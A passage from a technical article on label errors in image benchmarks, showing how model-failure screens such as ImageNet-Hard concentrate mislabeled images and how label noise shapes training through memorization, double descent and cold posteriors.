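| ImageNet-Hard | CLIP, an image–text model, misses it in all 324 crops | 10,980 |
| ImageNet-D | Four models miss it | 4,835 |

Zhang and colleagues found that when more models had to fail an image for it to be kept, new models did worse on the kept images. They take this as a sign that those images are harder. But one would expect the same result if more of them had wrong labels, because a model that identifies a mislabeled image correctly is marked wrong.

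*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) found that 11.5% of ImageNet's validation images are misclassified by at least ten of eleven very different models. Removing known label errors hardly changed the pattern, which made such errors seem a minor part of the problem. But the known errors came from confident learning, which misses many.

### How a screen concentrates wrong labels

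Guo ran hundreds of screens on ImageNet's validation set, using ReImageNet to tell which labels are wrong. One identity links the quantities involved:

θ = πc/f

In a set of N images, π is the share with a wrong label, f is the share of all images that a screen keeps, c is the share of wrongly labeled images that it keeps, and θ is the share of kept images with a wrong label. The screen keeps fN images, of which πcN have a wrong label, so θ = πc/f. A screen therefore raises the share of wrong labels whenever c is larger than f.

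In the strictest screen, all 66 supervised classifiers had to fail, and 1,892 of the 50,000 images survived. Leaving out images with unsure annotations, 1,833 of 48,912 survived, so f is 3.75%. Of these survivors, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Solving the identity for c gives

c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.0375/0.111 = 0.21

About 21% of the wrongly labeled images survive. For correctly labeled images, the same calculation gives (1 − θ)f/(1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.0375/0.889, or 1.6%. Wrongly labeled images are therefore more than 12 times as likely to survive.

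Milder screens show how the imbalance builds up:

| Screen | All images surviving (f) | Wrong labels surviving (c) | Correct labels surviving | Survivors with a wrong label (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet-D's four models fail | 10.8% | 40% | 7% | 41% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.7% | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

Keeping only the images that all 66 models fail removes most of the wrongly labeled ones, because model predictions match many wrong labels and each added model is another chance of a match. But going from one model to 66 removes about two-thirds of the remaining images with wrong labels and more than nine-tenths of those with correct labels, so wrong labels make up a larger share of the images left.

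The correctly labeled survivors aren't all hard images either. Of the 1,833 survivors, 26% have a correct label but show several labeled objects, so a model may have named a different one. Only 204 (11%) belong in a test of difficulty, because they are correctly labeled images of a single object and none of the 66 models named a class that is present.

ReImageNet's annotators may have made more mistakes on these images than on ordinary ones. But the result doesn't depend on their labels alone, since 69% of the remaining images are mislabeled according to ReaL.

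Guo also ranked all the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the original label, and took the same number of images from the bottom of the ranking. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and 77% were also in the earlier selection. Ranking images this way is a standard method of finding label errors, so a strict screen does nearly the same job as an error detector, except that the creators of a hard test set keep the images the screen flags.

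### Predicting the share of wrong labels

How much a screen concentrates errors depends mostly on how few images it lets through. Guo fitted a power law, c = eᵃfᵝ, to screens built from the 66 classifiers. Substituting it into the identity gives

predicted θ = π × eᵃ × fᵝ⁻¹

For screens that require more models to fail, a is 0.389 and β is 0.581. ImageNet-D's rule keeps 10.8% of ImageNet's validation images, so the predicted share of wrong labels is 0.1106 × e^0.389 × 0.108^(−0.419), or 41.5%, and the measured share is 41.4%. Each time the share of images kept halves, the share of wrong labels among them grows by a factor of 2^0.419, or 1.34. The factor is 1.49 if the screen instead requires a single model to fail on more views of each image. The law can't hold for very strict screens, because the predicted share of wrong labels would exceed 100% once a screen kept fewer than about 1.3% of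 the images.

The curve also predicts screens built from other kinds of model. Guo tested it on 213 screens built from image–text models and 181 built from models with very large training sets, and the mean error was 2.4 percentage points for each group. These screens used the same photographs as the original fit, so the test doesn't show whether the curve holds for new images.

Other tests went less well:

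| Screen | Predicted wrong labels | Measured wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard's rule, on ImageNet | 47% | 54% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, on ImageNet | 60% | 24% |
| ImageNetV2, one ResNet-50 fails | 27% | 27% |
| ImageNetV2, at least 50 of 66 models fail | 33% | 43% |
| ImageNetV2, all 66 models fail | 46% | 67% |

ImageNet-A's rule limits models to 200 classes, which prevents many confusions, such as mistaking one terrier for another. Only 2.3% of the images pass the screen, so it looks very strict. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% pass and 28% of those have a wrong label, within 4 points of the prediction. Restricting the classes removes about 72% of the wrongly labeled images that would otherwise pass and 65% of the correctly labeled ones. The restriction therefore shrinks the test set but doesn't much change how well the screen separates wrong labels from correct ones.

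On CIFAR-10, mislabeled images made up a larger share of what the strictest screens left than the curve predicts. The curve's predictions were off by a mean of 10.1 points over 200 screens. Only 0.8% of all CIFAR-10 labels are wrong according to the human votes, but 7 of the 13 images left by one screen were mislabeled. Good CIFAR-10 models make very few mistakes on correctly labeled images, so few of those images remain after screening.

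ImageNetV2 appears to show the same effect, but this depends on which labels are used. The predicted curve is too low when compared with the reannotation by Anzaku and colleagues. When Guo used the two model judges instead, the measured share of wrong labels in the strictest screen was 53%, slightly below the predicted 58%.

### Disputed answers in VQA v2

A similar problem arises in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten gave it. One question asks what kind of traveler would appreciate an advertisement on a bus. The official answer is "london traveler", which three people gave.

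In a sample of 50,000 VQA v2 questions, 19% have a disputed answer. The share is typically 44% among questions that a single multimodal language model fails, and 66% among those that all six tested models fail. The curve fitted to ImageNet predicts these shares with a mean error of 1.6 percentage points, using only VQA v2's overall share of disputed answers and the share of questions failed.

A disputed answer can still be correct, but these screens counted any answer other than the label as a failure. VQA's own scoring gives full credit for any answer that at least three people gave. Under that rule, the curve's mean error rises to 7.9 points, and it predicts that 67% of answers in the strictest screen are disputed, when the actual share is 77%.

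AdVQA, a related benchmark, consists of questions that people wrote to fool a model. Guo expected it to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, but it has fewer, at 10.5%. After seeing this result, Guo attributed it to a check by AdVQA's creators, who had asked other people whether each question was valid and dropped the ones that failed. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that careful checking can remove the disputed questions that selecting for model failures tends to add.

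### Two published test sets

Guo audited ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A directly, because rerunning a screen on ImageNet doesn't show how good the labels of a published test set are. Published test sets use different images, which their creators checked by hand after screening.

Taesiri and colleagues removed 2,280 images with doubtful labels from ImageNet-Hard, after one of them had flagged 3,133 and students had reviewed those. They also removed 370 images from overlapping classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", but estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong.

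About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so ReImageNet's labels apply to that half. Guo could match 5,464 of these images that have a definite annotation, and for 32% of them, every answer that ImageNet-Hard accepts is wrong. ImageNet-Hard accepts ReaL's labels as well as the original one, but this rarely helps, because the original label is the only accepted answer for 93% of the matched images.

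The 32% may be less precise than the number of images suggests, because the same photograph may appear more than once. According to Taesiri and colleagues' figures, CLIP fails on all 324 crops for only about 600 unaltered ImageNet photographs, so most of the matched images must be copies with added fog, blur or other damage. This damage can also cause models to fail for reasons unrelated to the label.

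The human annotator whom Guo also tested on known labels checked a sample of 200 sketches, household objects and other images from the rest of ImageNet-Hard, without seeing any model's answer. The annotator could judge 143 of the labels and marked 41% of those as wrong. Correcting for the annotator's tendency to miss wrong labels raises the estimate to 57%. The share of wrong labels in the whole test set would then be 44%, or 36% without the correction.

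ImageNet-A has a much lower rate of label errors. The same annotator judged 140 of 200 sampled labels and found 10% of those 140 wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. ImageNet's rate is 11.1% overall and 6.5% for the 200 classes it shares with ImageNet-A, and both figures fall within that interval. Guo concludes that ImageNet-A shows no measurable concentration of errors. The conclusion is tentative because the annotator marked the other 60 images as unclear. If all of their labels were wrong, the error rate in the sample would be 37%.

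The way Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images makes a low figure believable. They left out classes that tend to overlap and had graduate students memorize the rest. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 passed the screen. They cut these to 1,452 by limiting how often each kind of mistake could appear, then picked 80 by hand.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones gained at least 8 points on it for every point they gained on ImageNet. The best model Guo tested matched 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 600 images. Better models could hardly have overcome most of ImageNet-A's difficulty if it had come from wrong labels, so much of it was difficulty for ResNet-50 in particular.

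### Lower bounds for other test sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated ImageNetV2's label errors using the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree, then applied the same method to five other test sets with ImageNet's classes. For each set, they subtract the ImageNet error rate for only the classes in that set.

| Test set | Shared answers that conflict with the label | Shared answers wrong on ImageNet | Minimum wrong labels |
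|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 (4.4%) |
| ImageNet-A | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and toys) | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 (5.6%) |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 (2.3%) |
| CounterAnimal (animals) | 4.8% | 2.0% | 293 (2.2%) |

For ImageNet-A, the models agree on 3,541 images, and (0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 gives the 433 errors.

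As with ImageNetV2, these are lower bounds only if the models' shared answers are wrong no more often on the new images than on ImageNet. This assumption is weakest for ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because they mislead models. If 14.8% of the two models' shared answers were wrong, the calculation would be consistent with no wrong labels. The true number of wrong labels could also be much higher than the bound, since the method doesn't count any errors among the 3,959 images on which the models disagree. The annotator's 10% is compatible with the bound of 5.8% and is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how models behave.

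### Lenient and strict rescoring

Correcting ImageNet-Hard's answers can raise scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the original labels still count as correct. Guo tried two scoring rules on the ImageNet half. Lenient scoring adds ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers and keeps the original label, even if it is wrong. Strict scoring accepts only ReImageNet's labels and leaves out images that contain no ImageNet class.

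| Scoring | Images | Best model, old answers | Best model, new answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% | +8.0 |
| Strict | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% | +1.0 |

Lenient scoring can only raise a model's score, because it adds accepted answers and removes none. Under strict scoring, 26% of the best model's former errors become correct, but 13% of its former successes become errors because it had matched a wrong label. The two changes nearly cancel, as they did for EVA-02 on ImageNet as a whole. The net gain under strict scoring is small enough that it could be due to chance.

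Neither rule changes the order of the models much. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. Across 103 models, it is 0.95 under lenient scoring and 0.93 under strict scoring, so at most about 4% of the pairs switch. In a sample from the whole test set, with the judges' corrections, τ is 0.90.

### When a correction changes the sign

Small changes can matter more for measures that compare a model with a trend. Taori and colleagues introduced one called effective robustness. More accurate models usually do better on hard test sets too, so a high score on a hard set doesn't by itself mean that a model copes unusually well with unfamiliar images. Let A₁ be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and A₂ its accuracy on the other test set. Then

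effective robustness = A₂ − b(A₁)

where b(A₁) is the accuracy on the other set that one would expect of an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 30% on the hard set, a model that scores 75% and 35% has an effective robustness of 5 points. Taori and colleagues restricted their comparison to test sets that people had reviewed for wrong labels, because otherwise even a perfect model would lose accuracy.

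Guo calculated the measure for 22 image–text models on ImageNet-Hard. Their average was −3.7 points with the original answers, which suggests that they are less robust than ordinary supervised classifiers, but +2.1 with corrected answers, which suggests that they are more robust.

The reversal depends on the judges' corrections. On the ImageNet half, where the corrections come from people, the average rises from −12.5 to −8.4 and stays negative. On the rest, it rises from +6.5 to +14.7, but there the judges chose partly from answers that an image–text model had proposed, which may favor similar models. The original figure isn't neutral either, because Taesiri and colleagues used an image–text model to screen the images and so selected ones that such models get wrong.

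### Hard images with verified labels

People can check the images that models fail before anyone uses them as a test. Vasudevan and colleagues did this with ImageNet-M, a set of 68 images on which top models had made obvious mistakes. A good model should get nearly all of them right.

Guo began with the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong, and kept the 444 that both ReaL and ReImageNet confirm as showing only the labeled class. On the full 5,735, 36 models not used in the screening averaged 22% accuracy, and about half their errors were on images with wrong labels. On the 444 verified images they averaged 44%, compared with 79% on the whole validation set. The verified images are still hard, but the models looked much worse on the unverified set. The models' rankings on the two sets also differed somewhat, with a τ of 0.85 and one model moving eight places.

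## What does label uncertainty do to training?

A benchmark's training labels usually have the same kinds of faults as its test labels. What a model learns from an ambiguous or mislabeled image depends mainly on how many similar images it trains on and whether it is large enough to fit each one separately.

### From 60/40 to certainty

Cross-entropy loss is lowest, on average, when a model's output equals the label distribution. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 near-copies of the shape that could be a 4 or a 9, of which 600 are labeled "4" and 400 "9". A network that can't tell the copies apart has to give them all the same probability q of being a 4, so its total loss on them is

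−600 ln q − 400 ln(1 − q)

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 copies of an ambiguous digit, 600 labeled "4" and 400 labeled "9", and the network assigns probability q to "4" and 1 − q to "9". The total cross-entropy loss on these copies is lowest at q = 0.6. During training, each copy labeled "4" raises the network's score for "4" by an amount proportional to 1 − q, and each copy labeled "9" lowers it by an amount proportional to q. At q = 0.6 these changes cancel, because 600 × 0.4 = 400 × 0.6.

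If the training set has only one image of a shape that could be a 4 or a 9, and it is labeled "4", the loss on that image is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to "4". This loss falls as q rises, and a large network can keep raising q towards 1 without changing its answers to other images. The single label doesn't show that another annotator might have chosen "9".

A large enough network can also become certain about all 1,000 shapes, because no two are identical and it can fit each separately. If it then gives a new shape of this kind the label of the most similar training shape, it will answer "4" 60% of the time. The new shape's own label will also be "4" 60% of the time, so the two match in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. A network that had learned the 60/40 split would always answer "4" and match 60% of the time. The difference in expected loss is larger. If the first network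 assigns each answer a probability of 0.99, its expected loss is 2.22 nats, compared with 0.673 for the second.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that large networks trained with some deliberately corrupted labels confidently predict the wrong label for a mislabeled training image and for inputs close to it. Small networks fit mostly the correctly labeled images and learned almost none of the corrupted labels.

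### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Fitting a label that the rest of the data doesn't support is called memorization. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines it by comparing two training runs, one with the image and one without:

memorization = P(model outputs the label, trained with the image) − P(model outputs the label, trained without it)

A label counts as memorized if the difference is large, for example above 0.5. The average difference over all training images equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy.

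*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested how much networks can memorize by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and training standard networks with unchanged settings. The table compares the results for random and original labels, both without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, original labels |
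|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

A network trained on random labels necessarily has chance-level test accuracy. The Inception network's average memorization, by Feldman's measure, is about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with the original ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels, and about 90% with the usual regularization turned on. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on real ones.

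Networks trained on random labels don't have high training error, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the training labels are right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the error should have been high if training, in effect, limited networks to simple patterns, which had been the usual explanation for why they do well on new images.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the labels randomized. The networks still fitted every training label, by learning the real pattern and memorizing the labels that didn't fit it, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

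### Learning from mostly wrong labels

In that experiment, more noise also meant fewer correct labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues separated the two in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept every correctly labeled example, added α randomly labeled examples for each one, and tested the networks on clean labels.

| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Best network's accuracy |
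|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (top-5) |

If a training set has 100 random labels for every correct one, an image of a 4 has the label "4" about 11 times in 101 and each other label about 10 times. "4" is still the most common label, so a network that learned the label distribution exactly would classify every 4 correctly. But it would give "4" a probability of only about 11%. High accuracy after this kind of training therefore doesn't mean the network's probabilities are useful on clean digits.

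The extra examples were mostly repeats of the same images with different labels, so even a large network couldn't fit them all. That limit doesn't seem to explain why memorization did so little harm, because accuracy was essentially the same when Rolnick and colleagues attached the random labels to different MNIST digits instead.

The number of correct labels mattered more. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when α, the number of random labels per correct one, was 10. It needed about 10,000 when α was 50, which made a training set of about 510,000 examples. The type of network mattered too. When α was 100, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only about 40% accuracy.

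Rolnick and colleagues also ran tests with 20 noisy labels per correct one in which some wrong labels were more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. In all these experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the image's class, not on what the individual image looked like.

### A peak in test error

Label noise can also make a larger model worse than a smaller one. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained versions of ResNet-18, from very narrow to standard width, for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels on up to 20% of the training images. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

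The peak came where the networks were just large enough to fit all the training labels. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network of this size has effectively only one way to fit the data, so fitting even a few wrong labels disrupts its answers everywhere else. Similarly, a curve with barely enough freedom to pass through every point on a graph will swing wildly to reach a stray one. A larger network has many ways to fit the same labels, and training can find one in which the wrong labels have little effect on its other answers.

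Without added noise, the CIFAR-10 curve had a plateau instead of a peak. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a Windows on Theory blog post about the work, describes the noiseless peak as much smaller and easy to miss. Later experiments also linked double descent to label noise. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), small networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits showed double descent with 10% and 20% label noise. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) traces the peak to variance, which is how much a model's predictions change from one training set to another. Variance rises and then falls as networks grow, and label noise raises its peak.

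Training a network for longer can have the same effect as making it larger. When a large network is trained on noisy labels, its test error can fall, rise as the network begins to fit the wrong labels, and then fall again. More data may not help either, because fitting a larger training set takes a larger network, which shifts the peak in test error toward larger networks. For some network sizes, training on four times as much CIFAR-10 data brought no improvement.

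Nakkiran and colleagues don't think label noise is the fundamental cause of the peak in error. They imagine wrong labels that follow a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. These labels wouldn't be random, so the Bayes error wouldn't change, but they would be just as hard for the network to fit, and its error would peak in the same way. Networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, showed a peak without any added noise.

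The peak also matters less in practice than it first seemed to, because it usually disappears if developers stop training when accuracy on held-out images is highest. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps for this reason. Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in a linear model and traces the first reports back about three decades.

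### Why memorizing can help

Feldman argues that preventing a network from memorizing any images, including mislabeled ones, would usually make it less accurate, because many correctly labeled images are also one of a kind.

In his model, each class is a mixture of many small groups, such as one species of bird seen from below. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, so some groups will have only one image in the training set. Unless the network can work out that image's label from other groups, it has to memorize the label to do well on the rest of the group. Feldman proves that

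expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single-image groups that the network gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a group that turned up exactly once among the n training images. If α is a group's frequency,

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training images, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the images are then the only one from their group, and τ is 0.47/50,000. Getting all of these images wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so guessing reduces this to about 7 points. That is a large increase, since the lowest possible error is about 15%.

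Memorizing an image helps only if similar images appear later, and a single example can't show whether they will or whether its own label is right. If a training set had a single camel spider labeled "tick", like the one Northcutt and colleagues found, a network couldn't distinguish it from an unusual tick with a correct label. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, describes mislabeled images and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training.

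Feldman's argument also applies to labels that may be wrong. Memorizing a label still gives the best expected accuracy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. The expected accuracy lost by not memorizing it is proportional to the gap in probability between it and the next most likely label. If the given label has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 40% chance, the loss is a fifth of what it would be if the label were certain.

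The argument doesn't apply to a mislabeled image that resembles many correctly labeled ones, such as a sidewinder labeled "horned viper". The network could infer the right label from the other images in ImageNet's sidewinder class, and memorizing the wrong one can only do harm.

Some evidence comes from training methods designed for privacy, which prevent a network from memorizing individual labels. On MNIST, Feldman cites accuracies of 98% with such a method and 99.2% without it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures are 82.7% and 92.8%. This evidence is indirect because privacy methods also restrict learning in other ways. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites more direct support from later image experiments, but warns that memorizing may hurt when many labels are wrong and that it is unclear how far the theory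 applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features may also help a network handle new combinations of them.

### Cold posteriors

The networks discussed so far treat single labels as too reliable, whereas Bayesian neural networks appear to treat them as not reliable enough. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many sets of parameters instead of choosing one set. Each set's weight in the average is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the training labels. The resulting distribution over parameters is called the posterior.

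By the rules of probability, this weighting should give the best predictions if its assumptions are right. But in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) got much better results on CIFAR-10 with a "cold posterior", which is the posterior raised to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T well below 1. Suppose one network gives an image's label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. At T = 1, the standard rule, the image multiplies the first network's weight relative to the second's by 1.5. At T = 1/3, it multiplies it by 1.5³, or about 3.4. Cooling therefore makes each label count as stronger evidence than it does under the standard rule.

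Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that benchmark labels are stronger evidence than the standard likelihood assumes, because of how benchmark creators choose the images. In his model, S annotators label each candidate image independently, and the image enters the benchmark only if they all agree. If a network gives a class probability q, the chance of S matching votes for that class is qˢ. The standard likelihood uses q, as if one person had labeled the image, and so overstates how uncertain the label is. Using qˢ has the same effect on the likelihood as setting the temperature T to 1/S.

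The match isn't exact, because a full calculation would also need the rejected images, which nobody has. In simulations, the best temperature fell as S rose, but was only roughly 1/S.

Aitchison also tested the theory on real images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy photographs each classified by about 50 volunteers. He made one dataset from the 12,500 galaxies on which volunteers agreed most, keeping the classes in their original proportions, and another from 12,500 galaxies chosen at random. Cooling changed test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement dataset, but by only about 20% on the random one.

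Aitchison also ran a test with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. Cooling helped a great deal when he trained on these images with their single original labels, but far less when he trained on all the votes. He acknowledges that this difference is partly built into the test, since 50 votes make the likelihood about 50 times stronger. A more independent test added random errors to the labels, and the benefit of cooling disappeared and eventually reversed, as the theory predicts.

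### Is curation the cause?

Humans checked both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Aitchison's theory predicts that cooling will help on both. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) found that it helped on neither dataset when they turned off data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image). *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) had also identified augmentation as the key factor.

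Noci and colleagues then simulated curation, using copies of a trained network as the annotators. Cooling helped when they removed disputed images from both the training and test sets, but not when they removed them only from the training set. They also produced the effect without augmentation or simulated curation, by training on a small random part of SVHN. The prior has more influence when there is less data, so they took this as a sign that the usual priors are poor. They concluded that cold posteriors have several causes.

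Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, 2022) propose that these causes all work by making the model assume too much label uncertainty. In their analysis, the standard likelihood counts each label as one observation. If there are 100 classes and every set of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand, one observation raises the expected probability of the labeled class only from 1/100 to 2/101, about 2%. At a likelihood temperature of 0.01, the label counts as 100 observations and the expected probability rises to 101/200, or 50.5%. Real networks' priors don't make all outputs equally plausible, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

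Augmentation further weakens the labels' influence on the posterior. If the network trains on K versions of an image, each version's likelihood is raised to the power 1/K in the posterior. If the network's predictions for these versions were unrelated, this would be the same as setting the temperature T to K for the original image, and cooling would mostly undo the effect of augmentation. Results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Simple flips worked best at about T = 1, random crops at 0.01 to 0.1, and AugMix, which produces very varied images, at 0.0001 or below.

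Kapoor and colleagues also tried to remove the need for cooling. Their noisy Dirichlet model keeps the standard likelihood but adds a prior that favors confident predictions on each training image, without specifying the class. With this prior, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same at every temperature, even with augmentation. The best setting changed when they added label noise, so a developer still has to decide how reliable the labels are.

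This account explains more of the evidence than curation alone, and curation can still be one reason to trust the labels more. The explanation is still debated. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps only when the Bayesian model underfits, and that wrong assumptions don't fully explain the effect because they can also cause overfitting. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a surprising sign that the model may be misspecified.

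### Tests without the ambiguous images

Curation that keeps only images whose labelers agree can make a test set easier than the task it stands for. Suppose 20% of candidate photographs are split 60/40 between two classes, and the rest are clear. If one person labels each photograph, the best possible classifier matches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of the labels. If instead three people label each one and only unanimous cases stay, an ambiguous photograph survives with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. Ambiguous photographs then make up 6.5% of the test set, and 77% of them have the more likely label. The best possible accuracy rises to 98.5% without any change to the classifier.

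When a classifier is in use, nobody removes ambiguous photographs or handwriting first. A machine that reads census forms has to deal with digits that NIST's workers could reject as unreadable.

Aitchison's networks were far more accurate on galaxies that volunteers agreed about than on randomly chosen ones. Part of that difference may come from training, because each network was trained and tested on the same kind of galaxies. Comparing the three versions of ImageNetV2 avoids this problem because the same models were tested on all three. Those models were also more accurate on the images that annotators selected most often, though ambiguity is only one reason annotators might select an image less often.

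ImageNet's filter was weaker than the one in Aitchison's model, because annotators judged one proposed class at a time and didn't have to be unanimous. It probably removed many photographs in which the object was hard to make out, but few photographs of lookalikes such as ferrets and polecats.

### Noise that depends on the image

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) models label noise as the probability of each observed label given both the image and its true class. Most of the experiments above used a simpler kind of noise, in which the image has no effect on the label beyond its true class. Whether the noise depends on the image in this way matters more than the number of wrong labels.

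Suppose 30% of the 4s in a dataset have the label "9". If the errors are random, every kind of 4 is still labeled "4" most of the time. With enough data, a model will learn to call them all "4", which is correct but matches only 70% of the labels. If the mislabeled 30% are instead exactly the 4s with a closed top, the model will learn to call those "9". It will match all the labels but be right about only 70% of the 4s. If each model is tested on labels with the same kind of errors as its training labels, the worse model will get the higher score. More training data would help in the first case but reinforce the mistake in the second.

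People's labeling mistakes depend at least partly on the individual image, not just its class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add new human labels to the CIFAR images so that researchers can study real errors instead of simulated ones. It also reports a statistical test of whether the errors depend only on the class. If they did, different groups of similar images within a class should have the same error rates, apart from chance. The human labels didn't fit that pattern, and networks memorized these errors too.

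ImageNet's label errors aren't random either, since EVA-02's predictions match far more of the wrong labels than they would by chance. Rolnick and colleagues' ImageNet result therefore doesn't show that the dataset's real label errors are harmless.

Image-dependent errors are also harder to find from a model's behavior during training. Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorize exceptions later, so a label that the network takes a long time to learn may be wrong. Pickler and colleagues compared many ways of using this to find simulated and real errors. No method was best for every kind of noise, but one was consistently near the top. It averages the network's probabilities over the whole of training and measures how far the given label falls below the most probable alternative. This should work well for a lone mistake among correctly labeled images. It is less likely to flag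 a ferret labeled "polecat" if the training set has many other ferrets with that label, because the network will learn the mistake as a pattern.

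## Does training on several labels or soft labels give better models?

If a training image shows several objects, developers can give it several labels. If it is ambiguous, they can give it a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes. A soft label of 50% "hammer" and 50% "screwdriver" suits an object that could be either, but a photograph that shows both tools needs a separate "yes" for each.

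### Crops that miss the object

Developers rarely train on whole photographs, which makes the single-label problem worse. Each time it uses an image, the standard training program picks a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of it, resizes the rectangle, and trains on it with the whole photograph's label. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. A crop may contain only the barn, but training still pushes the network to predict "ox".

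Yun and colleagues took 100 random crops of every validation image and compared them with boxes drawn around the labeled object. 8% of the crops missed the object completely. At that rate, one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images includes about 100,000 crops without the labeled object. Only 23.5% of crops had an overlap above 50%, measured as the area the crop and box share divided by the total area they cover. This second figure overstates the problem, because a small crop from the middle of a large ox has a low overlap but shows only ox.

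### Separate outputs and fewer doubtful labels

A classifier's probabilities normally have to sum to 1, so it can't be sure of both a hammer and a screwdriver. Beyer and colleagues instead gave the network 1,000 separate yes-or-no outputs. If qₖ is the probability of "yes" for class k and the image's label is y, the loss is

−ln q_y − Σ ln(1 − qₖ), summed over every class k other than y

This sigmoid loss lets the network give several classes a high probability at once, but training on single labels doesn't lead it to do so, because the loss penalizes a high output for every unlabeled class, including classes that are in the picture. If half the photographs of a hammer with a screwdriver are labeled "hammer" and half "screwdriver", the expected loss is lowest when each of the two outputs is 50%, as with the standard loss. Any advantage over the standard loss must therefore come from how training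 behaves on limited data.

Beyer and colleagues also removed images with doubtful labels. They split the training set into ten parts and, as in confident learning, checked each label with a model that had not trained on it, here a BiT-L model trained on the other nine parts. They dropped the roughly 10% of images whose labels disagreed with BiT-L's predictions. This method also discards valid labels when BiT-L predicts a different object in the photograph, and it can miss systematic mistakes, such as ferrets labeled "polecat".

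The table gives the median accuracy of three ResNet-50s for each method. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

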